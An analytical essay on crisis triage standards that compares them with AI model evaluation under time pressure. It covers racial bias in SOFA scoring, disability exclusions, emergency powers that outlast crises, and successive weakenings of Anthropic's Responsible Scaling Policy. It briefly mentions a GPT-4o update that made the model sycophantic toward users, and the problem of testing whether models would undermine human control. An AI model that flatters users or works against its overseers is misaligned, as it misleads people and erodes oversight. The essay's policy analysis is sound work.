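Counts of crisis standards activations differ because nobody has settled what qualifies. *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, from ASTHO, the association of state health officials, counts two official activations in 2020, in Arizona and New Mexico. The longer list also includes an April 2020 order in New Hampshire to adopt and activate the state's plan. Idaho, the clearest case, extended crisis standards to the whole state on September 16, 2021. Wyoming Public Media's *Idaho Enters Crisis Standards Of Care, Region Struggles Against COVID-19 Surge* (2021) describes the standards as instructions for hospital workers on how to ration care.

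### SOFA scores and race

Most US protocols ranked patients at least partly by SOFA score. One of its six parts measures kidney function by the level of creatinine in the blood, and Black patients have higher average creatinine than White patients whose kidneys work equally well. A Black patient could therefore get points for organ failure, and lose priority, without being any sicker. Even a perfectly accurate score will put Black patients lower on the list if they arrive at the hospital sicker because they had worse care beforehand.

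*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) tested the first possibility using the records of 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. Black and White patients had the same median score, 4, but Black patients were somewhat less likely to die at a given score. Under Pennsylvania's rule, which gives top priority to scores below 6, 2.7% of Black patients in the top tier died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points under New York's and Maryland's rules.

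To estimate how many Black patients the rules would wrongly give lower priority, the researchers raised the cutoff for Black patients by two points, the amount needed for Black and White patients who qualified for care to die at the same rate. The table shows the share of Black patients' intensive care stays that this change would affect.

| Protocol | Severe shortage | Intermediate shortage | Mild shortage |
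|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 15.6% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| New York | 9.0% | 2.3% | Not applicable |
| Maryland | 6.5% | 2.3% | None found |

The 15.6% figure represents 2,601 stays in which Black patients scored 6 or 7. From the study's counts, about 9.4% of these patients died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores, so the score exaggerated their risk by less than two percentage points. But only 3.8% of the White patients in the top tier died, so most of the 2,601 would not have lost a bed to someone with a worse chance of survival. They count as wrongly deprioritized because the method equalizes average death rates between the groups, which is one reasonable definition of fairness among several.

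These patients also fell ill before COVID-19. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports a similar pattern for SOFA and two other scores, which overpredicted deaths in every group, with the largest errors for African American and Hispanic patients. This evidence is only partly independent because Miller and colleagues used one of the same two databases.

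Tolchin and colleagues studied 2,320 COVID-19 patients admitted to the Yale hospitals between March and August 2020. Within a day of admission, 19.8% of Black patients had a score of 6 or more, compared with 13.5% of White patients and 10.9% of Hispanic patients. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and insurance, the odds of such a score were 1.49 times as high for Black patients as for White patients (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.99). The Yale protocol would therefore have lowered the priority of a larger share of Black patients. The study did not compare survival, so it can't show whether the scores were wrong.

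*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) did compare survival, in 2,554 patients from the same hospitals and almost the same months. The two Yale studies largely describe the same people, so they shouldn't count as two findings. Black patients again had higher SOFA scores, yet 11.0% of them died in the hospital, compared with 14.5% of White patients. Roy and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use SOFA to decide who gets care.

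Their data support a narrower conclusion, because the Black patients were younger, with a median age of 62 compared with 75 for the White patients. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, health and SOFA score, the odds of death were about the same (odds ratio 1.09, interval 0.77 to 1.54). Much of the problem may therefore be that the Yale protocol ignored age, which underestimates the survival chances of younger patients of any race. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, a study of 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals, found that each extra decade of age raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 SOFA points. Adding age to the score made its predictions fit White, Black and Hispanic patients better, although disparities remained. Age is probably not the whole explanation, because Miller and colleagues still found a small racial difference after adjusting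 for it.

The Boston network illustrates the second problem, an accurate score that still disadvantages a group. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, analyzed the 498 patients with complete scores. The system combined SOFA with other illnesses or life expectancy. It predicted deaths about equally well for Black and White patients, but it put 12 of the 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. The Black patients were more than twice as likely as the White patients to have COVID-19, and they arrived sicker. However, the difference in priority would no longer have been statistically significant if one of those 12 patients had scored slightly better.

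Other studies found no such harm. Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, scored 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals and found no link between race or ethnicity and priority. After adjustment, Black patients' scores averaged 1.00 times those of White patients (interval 0.89 to 1.12). Miller and colleagues object that this kind of study compares priorities without testing whether patients with equal priority were equally likely to survive. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the Yale study of 2,320 patients. In a simulation, Walsh and colleagues found that New York's rule would not have worsened existing disparities, and the Rochester simulation favored Black and Hispanic patients.

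The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on which patients reach a hospital, how old they are and what else the protocol counts. A hospital can't assume its protocol is fair just because another hospital's was. But none of these studies followed patients who were turned away under a protocol, so the racial harm from SOFA has been shown only in simulations.

An index that ranks AI threats could fail in both ways, though this is an inference from the medical cases. Evaluators who test a model mostly in English might underrate its danger to people who use it in other languages. Even an accurate index could rank a threat to a particular group low because developers are unlikely to act on the findings.

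### Patients excluded in advance

Exclusion criteria are harsher than scores because they turn some patients away without ranking them. In 2020, disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services that several states' plans excluded patients on the basis of disability, which federal law forbids. Alabama's plan, written in 2010, had described people with severe intellectual disabilities as poor candidates for ventilators. Alabama withdrew it in April 2020, and Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah revised their plans later that spring and summer.

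Ennis, Riggan and colleagues (2023), in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, report that the office worked to resolve complaints against at least five states during 2020 and 2021. It told states to avoid excluding whole categories of patients, and not to consider long-term survival or how many resources a patient would need. A strict utilitarian rule conflicts with the last instruction because it must count how long each patient would need a ventilator. Such a rule will tend to disfavor people whose disabilities slow their recovery.

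The complaints changed some plans but did not settle the matter. Ennis and colleagues examined the 32 detailed state triage procedures that were public in June 2023. Of these, 27 restricted care for patients with listed conditions or a limited life expectancy. Eleven excluded patients with certain conditions outright. Five of the eleven, including Utah's, excluded only patients with conditions that would kill them almost immediately, such as a cardiac arrest that did not respond to resuscitation. These exclusions are hard to call discriminatory, since a ventilator would not have helped. But 21 of the 32 procedures considered how long a patient might live after leaving the hospital, and Pennsylvania's considered the next five years.

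The thresholds also varied in ways that are hard to defend medically. Oklahoma lowered the priority of patients with class II heart failure, which causes mild symptoms during ordinary activity. New Mexico did so only for class IV, in which patients have symptoms even at rest. Some criteria, such as "loss of ability to smile" as a sign of severe dementia, relied heavily on the observer's judgment. Most of the states that listed conditions also let triage officers consider unlisted ones they judged equally serious.

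Lists of other illnesses could also affect racial groups differently. In the records Miller and colleagues used, adding such a list to Pennsylvania's rule lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of White patients. In Miami, a similar list lowered the priority of 16% of each group.

When Idaho extended its crisis standards statewide, disability organizations feared that hospitals would apply them against their members. ANCOR, an association of disability service providers, cites earlier litigation over similar standards as the reason for its concern in *Idaho, Montana and Alaska Announce Crisis Standards of Care at Hospitals* (2021). The discriminatory wording is documented, but there is no record of how many people it harmed. Complaints may have prevented some of the harm by getting the wording removed before hospitals needed it.

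Similarly, an AI developer could decide in advance that its evaluators will not examine a certain category of threat in any model. That decision may be right for the models it was based on, but if it is wrong for another model, nobody would check that model for the threat.

### Harm from the shortage itself

The Boston study also gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rule matters compared with the shortage. Riviello and colleagues simulated a hospital system that was 140 ventilators short for the 244 patients who had used one. Ranking by priority score led to 76 deaths among patients who had survived in reality, and a lottery led to 88. The choice of rule made a difference of 12 deaths, while at least 76 came from having too few ventilators. With a shortage of 30 ventilators, the score led to 8 such deaths and the lottery to 23, so the rule mattered relatively more when the shortage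 was mild. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group.

Those deaths are simulated, but researchers have measured the effects of crowded hospitals on real patients. *Hospital Strain During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers 5.9 million older US patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When COVID-19 patients made up more than 40% of a hospital's patients, rates of death and serious complications were nearly twice as high as before the pandemic. The results were similar for sepsis patients who did not have COVID-19, which suggests crowding was part of the cause. But patients may also have waited longer to seek help. The effect shrank when the researchers left out the first five months, perhaps because hospitals had learned to cope.

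Minority patients fared worse during these surges too. Rates of death and complications were 21% higher for Black patients than for White patients, 44% higher for Asian patients and 45% higher for Hispanic patients. Most of these hospitals had no formal rationing in force, so going without a protocol does not prevent racial disparities.

*Ethical Lessons from an Intensivist's Perspective* cites a study of 144,116 COVID-19 patients at 558 US hospitals that attributed about a quarter of their deaths to the surge in patient numbers. If that is roughly right, the surge did far more harm than the choice of ranking rule plausibly could have.

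In Idaho, the effects of declaring crisis standards are hard to separate from the effects of the conditions that led to the declaration. According to MuckRock's *Idaho COVID-19 surge drove patient transfers*, the northern Panhandle region spent more than 100 days under crisis standards, and Idaho hospitals had to transfer patients at least 6,300 times. But Kootenai Health, the main hospital in the north, refused 392 transfer requests in the three months before the declaration. Transfers across the state rose from about 1,200 a month to nearly 1,500 in May, four months before the declaration.

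The shortage also affected people in Washington, who had no part in Idaho's decisions. Washington hospitals admitted 2,109 Idaho patients between August and November 2021, and Washington's governor complained that his own residents could not get heart and cancer surgery. Washington never declared crisis standards. Its state-funded center for finding hospital beds arranged more than 3,500 transfers. Idaho launched an app for the same purpose in the week it declared statewide crisis standards, and hospitals used it for 68 requests in more than four months. Better coordination probably helped Washington, but the two states also differed in vaccination rates and hospital capacity.

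Postponed care is another harm with several causes. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that Idaho hospitals had put urgent and elective surgeries on hold. New Mexico limited non-essential surgery when it activated crisis standards in December 2020. *Operating in recurrent crises* (Bernstine, Edelstein and Spitzer, 2026) cites median falls of 42.3% in health care visits and 28.4% in hospital admissions during the pandemic. Lockdowns and fear of infection explain some of the decline, and some missed visits were probably unnecessary, so the figures don't measure how many people were harmed.

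Bernstine and colleagues also interviewed 18 decision-makers at an Israeli hospital outside the country's center. In normal times the hospital had ways of checking decisions for side effects, but during the pandemic managers watched the COVID-19 wards closely and often gave other departments less attention. Staff also said that what they learned in the pandemic helped them respond faster when war broke out in October 2023.

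In a *Lancet* study of 314 UK hospitals, Read and colleagues (2021) estimated that at least 11.3% of COVID-19 patients in the first wave had become infected after admission. Crisis measures such as reusing respirators may have contributed, but so did crowded wards and a lack of tests, and the estimate doesn't separate their effects.

The evidence on staff distress in Idaho is anecdotal. Staff told reporters that they had treated critically ill people in waiting rooms. One rural doctor waited hours to get a patient a bed in Boise, and the patient died soon after the transfer. Kootenai's critical care director said some workers were already leaving the profession, frustrated by deaths they considered unnecessary. A formal protocol can't relieve the distress of having too few beds, but it is supposed to relieve some of the burden on staff by giving rationing decisions to a separate triage team,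 as *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* explains.

AI evaluators may face a similar effect, though again this is an inference. If an urgent threat takes most of a team's time, the team's work on every other threat may get worse, even if it ranked the threats correctly.

### Blanket decisions and undeclared rationing

The best-known case of improvised triage in a US hospital took place at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Floodwater surrounded the hospital, the power failed, and helicopters and boats could take only a few patients at a time. In *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009), the journalist Sheri Fink describes how doctors sorted patients into three groups. Those who could sit up or walk would leave first. The last group included the very ill and everyone with a do-not-resuscitate order.

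A do-not-resuscitate order tells staff not to restart a patient's heart if it stops. It doesn't mean that the patient is dying or wants to be rescued last. The doctors used it as a quick substitute for judging each patient, and no established protocol ruled this out. Fink concluded that staff had injected at least 17 patients with morphine, a sedative or both as the evacuation was finally emptying the hospital. Workers later recovered 45 bodies. Police arrested a doctor and two nurses in 2006, but a grand jury declined to indict the doctor in 2007, and the intent behind the injections remains in dispute. It is unclear how many of the documented deaths better triage would have prevented, since heat, lost power and slow rescue would have killed some patients under any rules.

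In Britain, some doctors and care providers applied do-not-resuscitate notices to groups of people early in the pandemic. In March 2020, a family practice in Wales wrote to patients with serious illnesses asking them to agree to such notices, and the local health board apologized. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, investigated and published *Protect, respect, connect* in March 2021. Care providers told it about 9,679 notices that had taken effect since mid-March 2020. In 508 cases, or about 5%, nobody had agreed the notice with the person, a relative or a carer. Families and care staff also told the commission about blanket notices, although most of the providers it spoke to did not know of any.

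The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard more evidence about these notices in its 2024 hearings on health care, including from bereaved families. Making such a decision without consulting the person is a wrong in itself. The commission's figure measures that wrong, at least among the providers that answered, but not how many people died as a result. The notices also did not follow from a national triage protocol. Medical bodies and the commission had warned at the start of April 2020 against applying them to groups.

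Governments also made blanket decisions about liability. Caraccio, White and Jotwani (2020), in *No protocol and no liability*, criticize a New York law that gave health care institutions immunity for triage decisions during the pandemic. They argue that the state also needed guidelines to protect vulnerable patients. Medical Xpress reported that Hawaii's governor "quietly signed" a similar order in 2021. Staff who must ration care in a disaster need some legal protection, but immunity without rules removes one reason to decide carefully.

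The AI counterpart would be a waiver that lets a whole class of models skip an assessment, for example because they are updates to an earlier model. Judging by the British notices, the main danger is that a decision meant to save time on typical cases also covers unusual cases that need individual attention.

Undeclared rationing by hospitals was probably more common than any of this. The National Academy of Medicine's *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports that most jurisdictions had shortages serious enough to put patients or staff at risk, but far fewer declared a crisis. Polling by the emergency physician John Hick and other researchers, cited by MuckRock, found that most US hospitals had worked under some kind of crisis standards. Crises went undeclared partly for political reasons. In the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19*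 (2022), one speaker said that some leaders had been reluctant to activate crisis standards, or even to acknowledge that crisis conditions existed.

Many hospitals were also at contingency capacity, one level short of crisis. Quan points out in *Addressing Shortcomings in Contingency Standards of Care* that hospitals used contingency measures more widely than crisis standards, and with less formal guidance. If a nurse has twice the usual number of patients, care may get worse even if no one decided to ration it. The separate triage team takes over only under crisis standards, so until then the doctor at the bedside has to choose among patients.

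Researchers know least about this harm because undeclared rationing leaves few records. The sepsis results probably include some of it, but researchers can't use them to distinguish a doctor's choice to withhold care from an unintended delay. Formal protocols have attracted more criticism partly because critics could read them, and researchers were able to find the errors in SOFA because they had a written rule to apply to old records.

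If AI evaluators drop tests without recording it, outsiders will have the same difficulty. This too is an inference, but the GPT-4o update suggests how it could happen. The public learned that no launch test had checked for sycophancy only after users had encountered it. If a dropped test was for a danger users can't see, the public might never learn that it was dropped.

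## Why do temporary emergency rules become permanent?

Evaluators who drop a test to meet a deadline usually mean to bring it back. If they don't record that they dropped it, they may forget. But some temporary rules last for decades even though everyone knows they were meant to end. Three kinds of change can outlast an emergency.

- **A lowered standard.** People keep doing a task, but less well. A hospital that let nurses reuse masks during a shortage might go on doing so after deliveries resume.
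- **A narrowed scope.** People stop examining something. A developer that leaves a threat out of one round of tests may leave it out of the next round too.
- **Concentrated authority.** A few people decide what others used to decide or review. A government that lets police search homes without a judge's approval after an attack may keep that power.

A lowered standard tends to leave evidence, because patients get sicker or equipment fails. A narrowed scope is harder to notice, because the people who would have found the problem are no longer looking. Concentrated authority is often easy to see, but the people who hold it may not want to give it up.

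### How exceptions last

*Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economist Robert Higgs, describes a ratchet in the growth of the US government. The government expanded quickly during the world wars and the Great Depression, and afterward it shrank, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Suppose a government spends 100 before a war and would have spent 110 by the end of the decade in peacetime. If the war raises spending to 200 and it falls to 130 by then, the ratchet accounts for 20 of the increase and ordinary growth for the other 10.

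Higgs argued that wartime agencies and legal precedents outlasted the wars, and that voters came to accept a larger role for government. For instance, US employers still withhold income tax from wages, which Congress first required on a large scale in 1943 to help pay for the war. But some emergency rules last because they are good rules. Withholding is a convenient way to collect tax, and Congress might have adopted it even without the war.

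A standard can also slip without anyone declaring an emergency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had. They studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When later flights caused more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. In January 1986 a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

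Vaughan found that the staff had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but their idea of acceptable damage had changed. If a team relaxes a standard by 10% ten times, each change looks small, but only about 35% of the original standard is left.

Some people also come to depend on an exception. An agency may hire staff to use its emergency powers, or a company may plan its launches around a test it no longer runs. Not all such dependence is selfish. *Ethics in humanitarian settings* (Luyckx, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2024) discusses relief organizations that bring free dialysis for kidney failure to places that had none. If an organization leaves and nobody takes over, the community may feel betrayed.

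Finally, many emergencies have no agreed end. Hospital managers can tell from the number of free beds when a surge in patients has passed, but there is no similar measure for the end of a terrorist threat. An official who lifts emergency powers the day before an attack will be blamed, while one who keeps them a year too long probably won't be, so even officials who dislike the powers have a reason to wait.

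### Two theories of emergency powers

Legal and political theorists disagree about whether better rules could stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. In *State of Exception* (2003), the philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that suspending the law has become a normal way of governing. During such a suspension, the law formally remains in force but no longer protects people, and officials' decisions have the force of law without being law. Agamben thinks that specifying in a constitution when the government may suspend the law doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the suspension part of the legal system.

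The legal scholar Oren Gross also thinks emergencies and normal times are hard to keep apart. His remedy, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), is for governments to sometimes leave the law as it is and break it openly. An official who believes that a disaster requires an illegal act should commit it, admit it, and let the public decide afterward whether to approve the act or punish the official. The risk of punishment gives the official a reason to hesitate. Because the law stays the same, later officials do not inherit a looser version.

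The main objection to Gross is that a frightened public may approve almost anything, so public approval is least effective as a check when people need it most. His proposal also requires officials to be honest about breaking the law. If emergency rule is now the normal way of governing, as Agamben argues, it is hard to explain why so many emergencies end.

### US national emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Little recounts on History.com. The oldest was a banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the act, a new emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it.

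Presidents have repeatedly renewed many national emergencies. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the current number at 48, though such counts go out of date quickly. The oldest, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, dates from November 14, 1979, when Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency was still in force in June 2026, more than 46 years after it was declared.

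Renewal can become a formality. In 2014 the president ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place, and it was renewed again in May 2026. Another emergency, concerning Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president renewed it late. Presidents also declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to continue export controls because Congress had let the ordinary law lapse, and the last of these emergencies is still in force.

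However, the Brennan Center list shows that many emergencies end. Of the first 65, declared between 1979 and May 2020, only about 30 were still in force in June 2026. Some of the others ended only because a new emergency replaced them, but others ended without a replacement. The emergency for Hurricane Katrina lasted eight weeks. Nobody seems to have formally ended or renewed the one for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, so it should have expired by default after a year.

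The COVID-19 emergency is the clearest example of a large emergency that ended. The president declared it on March 13, 2020, and a congressional resolution ended it on April 10, 2023. Congress kept some pandemic rules for longer, such as wider Medicare coverage of remote appointments, which many patients found useful. The emergency probably ended partly because people could see that the pandemic had eased, and many were tired of the restrictions.

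Most of the emergencies that last get little public notice. All but six of the first 65 emergencies involved a law that lets the president restrict international transactions, which is the basis for many economic sanctions. A president who ends one of these emergencies may look soft on a hostile government. The total of 48 therefore reflects how the United States runs its sanctions more than how often it suspends ordinary law at home.

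### France's state of emergency

France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, during terrorist attacks that killed 130 people in and around Paris. The emergency let police search homes and the interior minister confine people to a particular place without a judge's prior approval. Police carried out more than 4,000 such searches. The initial declaration lasted 12 days, but parliament extended it six times.

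On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande announced that France's state of emergency would end on July 26. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. The emergency powers had not prevented the attack, but few politicians wanted to argue for giving them up that week.

The emergency ended on November 1, 2017, just after a new counterterrorism law had put milder versions of several of its powers into ordinary law. Officials could restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones around events. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them to July 2021, and then made them permanent.

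One can fairly say either that this emergency ended or that it became permanent. The new law was narrower. Police needed a judge's approval before searching a home, and officials could no longer confine a suspect to an area smaller than a municipality. But the authorities kept powers they had not had before November 2015, as Higgs's ratchet would predict. Gross would add that the milder powers are harder to remove, because they are now ordinary law and nobody has to declare an emergency to use them.

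### Prolonged substandard dialysis

Medicine shows more directly what happens when a lowered standard lasts too long. Patients with kidney failure commonly have dialysis three times a week. After an earthquake, a clinic with too few working machines might cut this to two shorter sessions so that everyone gets some treatment. Luyckx and colleagues say such compromises may be necessary for a few days but cannot continue for long, because patients deteriorate over time and die.

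They warn of a "slippery slope" in long emergencies, in which staff come to accept deviations from the standard as normal. Clinics in Sudan, where about 8,000 people were on this kind of dialysis before the war, and in Gaza, where about 1,000 were, have had to shorten sessions and offer fewer of them. Many patients in Sudan died when supplies ran out or no slots were free. These deaths are not good evidence of normalization, because the staff had little choice and would have provided more dialysis if they could.

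People farther from an emergency are more likely to come to see it as normal. Luyckx and colleagues observe that armed conflicts soon become a "new normal" and that outsiders' sense of duty tends to weaken. In Ukraine, by contrast, the European Union and others sent help at once, and kidney specialists organized supplies and even increased the number of transplants. Ukraine also had a stronger health system and neighbors that accepted patients, so outside attention only partly explains the difference.

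Dialysis also shows why the same departure from a standard can be right at first and wrong later. Two sessions a week may be the best choice in the first week of a disaster, but a doctor who checks only whether each week's plan is much worse than the previous week's may not notice when that schedule becomes dangerous.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's safety policy is a useful test of these ideas in AI because the company has published each version. The first, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which would require stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. They were loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic would pause training or delay release.

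Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help with defense. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. It added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

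The second version took effect in October 2024. Williams and Freund trace a much wider exception back to that version, and the text appears in a footnote to the May 2025 update. Under the exception, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding only a little to the total risk, which is close to the excuse it had ruled out a year earlier. Anthropic did not include the exception in its list of the most notable changes in the October 2024 version.

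Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic turned many of the stronger safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them on its own.

| Version | When Anthropic could use weaker safeguards | What it promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless state about to cause a global catastrophe | To consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
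| October 2024 to February 2026 | When another developer lacked equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Since February 2026 | By default, for many of the stronger safeguards that future models may need | To publish regular risk reports and safety goals |

On one reading, Anthropic's exception for weaker safeguards gradually became its normal policy. In 2023, only an imminent catastrophe could justify weaker safeguards. In 2024, a careless competitor could justify them, and by 2026 Anthropic needed no special justification for leaving out many of the stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund describe the last step as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if its competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them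 if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic justified this change by the danger of pausing alone while less careful rivals continued. It wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. A government that rewrote its constitution because it expected an emergency would go further than France did.

The reply is that Anthropic weakened its promises about the future more than its current practice. It kept the protections it already had, including security measures for its model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise could discourage Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, if admitting it would trigger a pause. With the wider exception in place, Anthropic could have kept the promise and still gone ahead by arguing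 that its own contribution to the risk was small.

The risk reports make some of this reasoning public. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the new version and became more positive as they studied it. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it is unlikely to keep. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

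Both readings are partly right. The reply is convincing about existing safeguards but less so about those that stronger models will need, which were the main purpose of the original promise. Gross's theory suggests that Anthropic could instead have kept the promise in place and, if competition ever required it, broken it openly and accepted the damage to its reputation. Critics could then have measured its conduct against the old standard.

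### Which changes lasted

Some smaller changes to the policy resemble normalization of deviance. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that one set was not designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. The company judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance. The new version of the policy allowed more time between tests and dropped the fixed margin.

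This is the sequence Vaughan described, in which people miss a standard, find that nothing bad happened, and adopt an easier one. But the longer interval also allowed more thorough tests, and Anthropic reported the lapses publicly, which makes it easier for outsiders to object.

The timing of other changes is harder to defend. In May 2025, Anthropic expanded the kinds of insiders whose thefts its next security standard did not have to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic explained that the relevant threats did not depend much on theft by such insiders. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. For a model that crossed this threshold, the policy at the time required Anthropic to argue in detail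 that it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

Anthropic had already decided to write sabotage risk reports for its most capable models, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as its warning, so the higher threshold did not end its work on the problem. But when a company raises a threshold just as its models approach it, people are likely to doubt the next one.

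In February 2026, Anthropic also narrowed the policy's scope by leaving out radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Authority did not clearly become more concentrated. The chief executive and another senior official still make most decisions, but in April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

It is unclear how the old commitment could return. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply, so they may do little to restore the old standard.

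Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, and its training delay that November is evidence of caution. But outsiders can't predict a voluntary delay or hold the company to one, as they could if it had promised to delay.

### Why the shortage in AI may not end

Most surges of patients end on their own, as patients recover or die, fewer new ones arrive, and supplies catch up. Once respirators were plentiful again in 2021, a manager who wanted to keep using crisis strategies would have had to explain why.

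A shortage of AI assessment may not resolve itself in this way. New models keep adding threats, and threats that evaluators set aside stay on the list. The team described earlier has 70 weeks for assessments that would take 130. If the work and the team's capacity both grow by 20% a year, the team will only ever be able to do 54% of the work. If its capacity grows by 30% a year while the work grows by 20%, it will catch up in almost eight years.

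These growth rates are invented, and the shortage could end sooner. AI might do much of the assessment if people could trust its results. Researchers could also develop tests that work on many models, or governments could slow the release of new ones. But each of these would be difficult, so the shortage probably won't end on its own the way many hospital surges do.

If the shortage does last eight years, calling it a temporary emergency is misleading. A hospital that was short of staff for eight years would be underfunded. Its managers would need to justify its normal standard of care and could not keep appealing to the first year's emergency.

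### How to act in a long emergency

People can also respond to a long emergency by acting less as though it were an emergency. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Anna Salamon, 2022) considers people who put parts of their lives on hold because of AI risk. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may sensibly skip sleep, but someone with a year will usually do better to sleep normally. The longer an emergency lasts, the less sense it makes to use up resources needed later.

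Salamon adds that it matters how well people understand the problem. If you know that paying the mortgage will save your home, working long hours at a dull job may be worth it. If you don't know what would help, you should usually protect your general abilities even in a short emergency, because you can't tell which of them you will need. She thought the most dangerous period for AI might come within a couple of years or more than thirty years later, and that people had a poor understanding of what to do about it. She concluded that most people should mostly live normally, more because of this poor understanding than because of the timing.

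She was writing about individuals, but teams of evaluators can also raise their output now by lowering it later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team gets 25% more done by postponing training, documentation and the upkeep of its tests, but each quarter of this reduces its output in the next quarter by 10%. After a year, the team has done 4.3 quarters' worth of normal work in four quarters. After a year and a half, it has done less than 5.9 in six, so it has fallen behind a team that worked normally. Emergency habits increase this team's total output only if the emergency lasts less than about a year and a half.

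Progress in AI since 2022 weakens part of Salamon's argument. If the most dangerous period is only a year or two away, sacrificing future capacity to get more done now makes more sense. Evaluators can also do some useful work quickly, such as searching old transcripts for incidents, and Salamon favors doing the obvious work where people know what it is. But evaluators still have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. For that problem, her advice to protect general abilities still seems right, and following it would mean putting research on tests ahead of another hurried assessment.

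A commenter on her essay noticed being drawn to emergencies because every move feels forced, which removes hard choices. The commenter also pointed out that calling something an emergency effectively gets other people's attention and effort, so people probably declare more emergencies than there are. This suggests that someone who doesn't benefit from an emergency should check whether it is still going on, though it doesn't show that AI risk is exaggerated.

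### Can weak standards spread?

An exception can also spread to other fields. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, fear that this will happen with military AI. They argue that society has not yet decided how much risk from AI it will accept, so AI companies and some safety organizations have used their own judgments instead. These groups cite a supposed arms race with China to justify adopting AI quickly, and militaries then accept systems that would fail traditional safety engineering.

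Military and civilian safety standards can set precedents for each other. Khlaaf and Myers West expect that if armed forces get used to unreliable AI, similar systems may become acceptable in policing, energy and border control. They also think that AI developers have weakened the meaning of safety terms. In traditional engineering, a safety case has to meet a limit that someone else has set, for a specific use in a defined environment. It is easier for a developer to choose its own limit and argue that it has met it.

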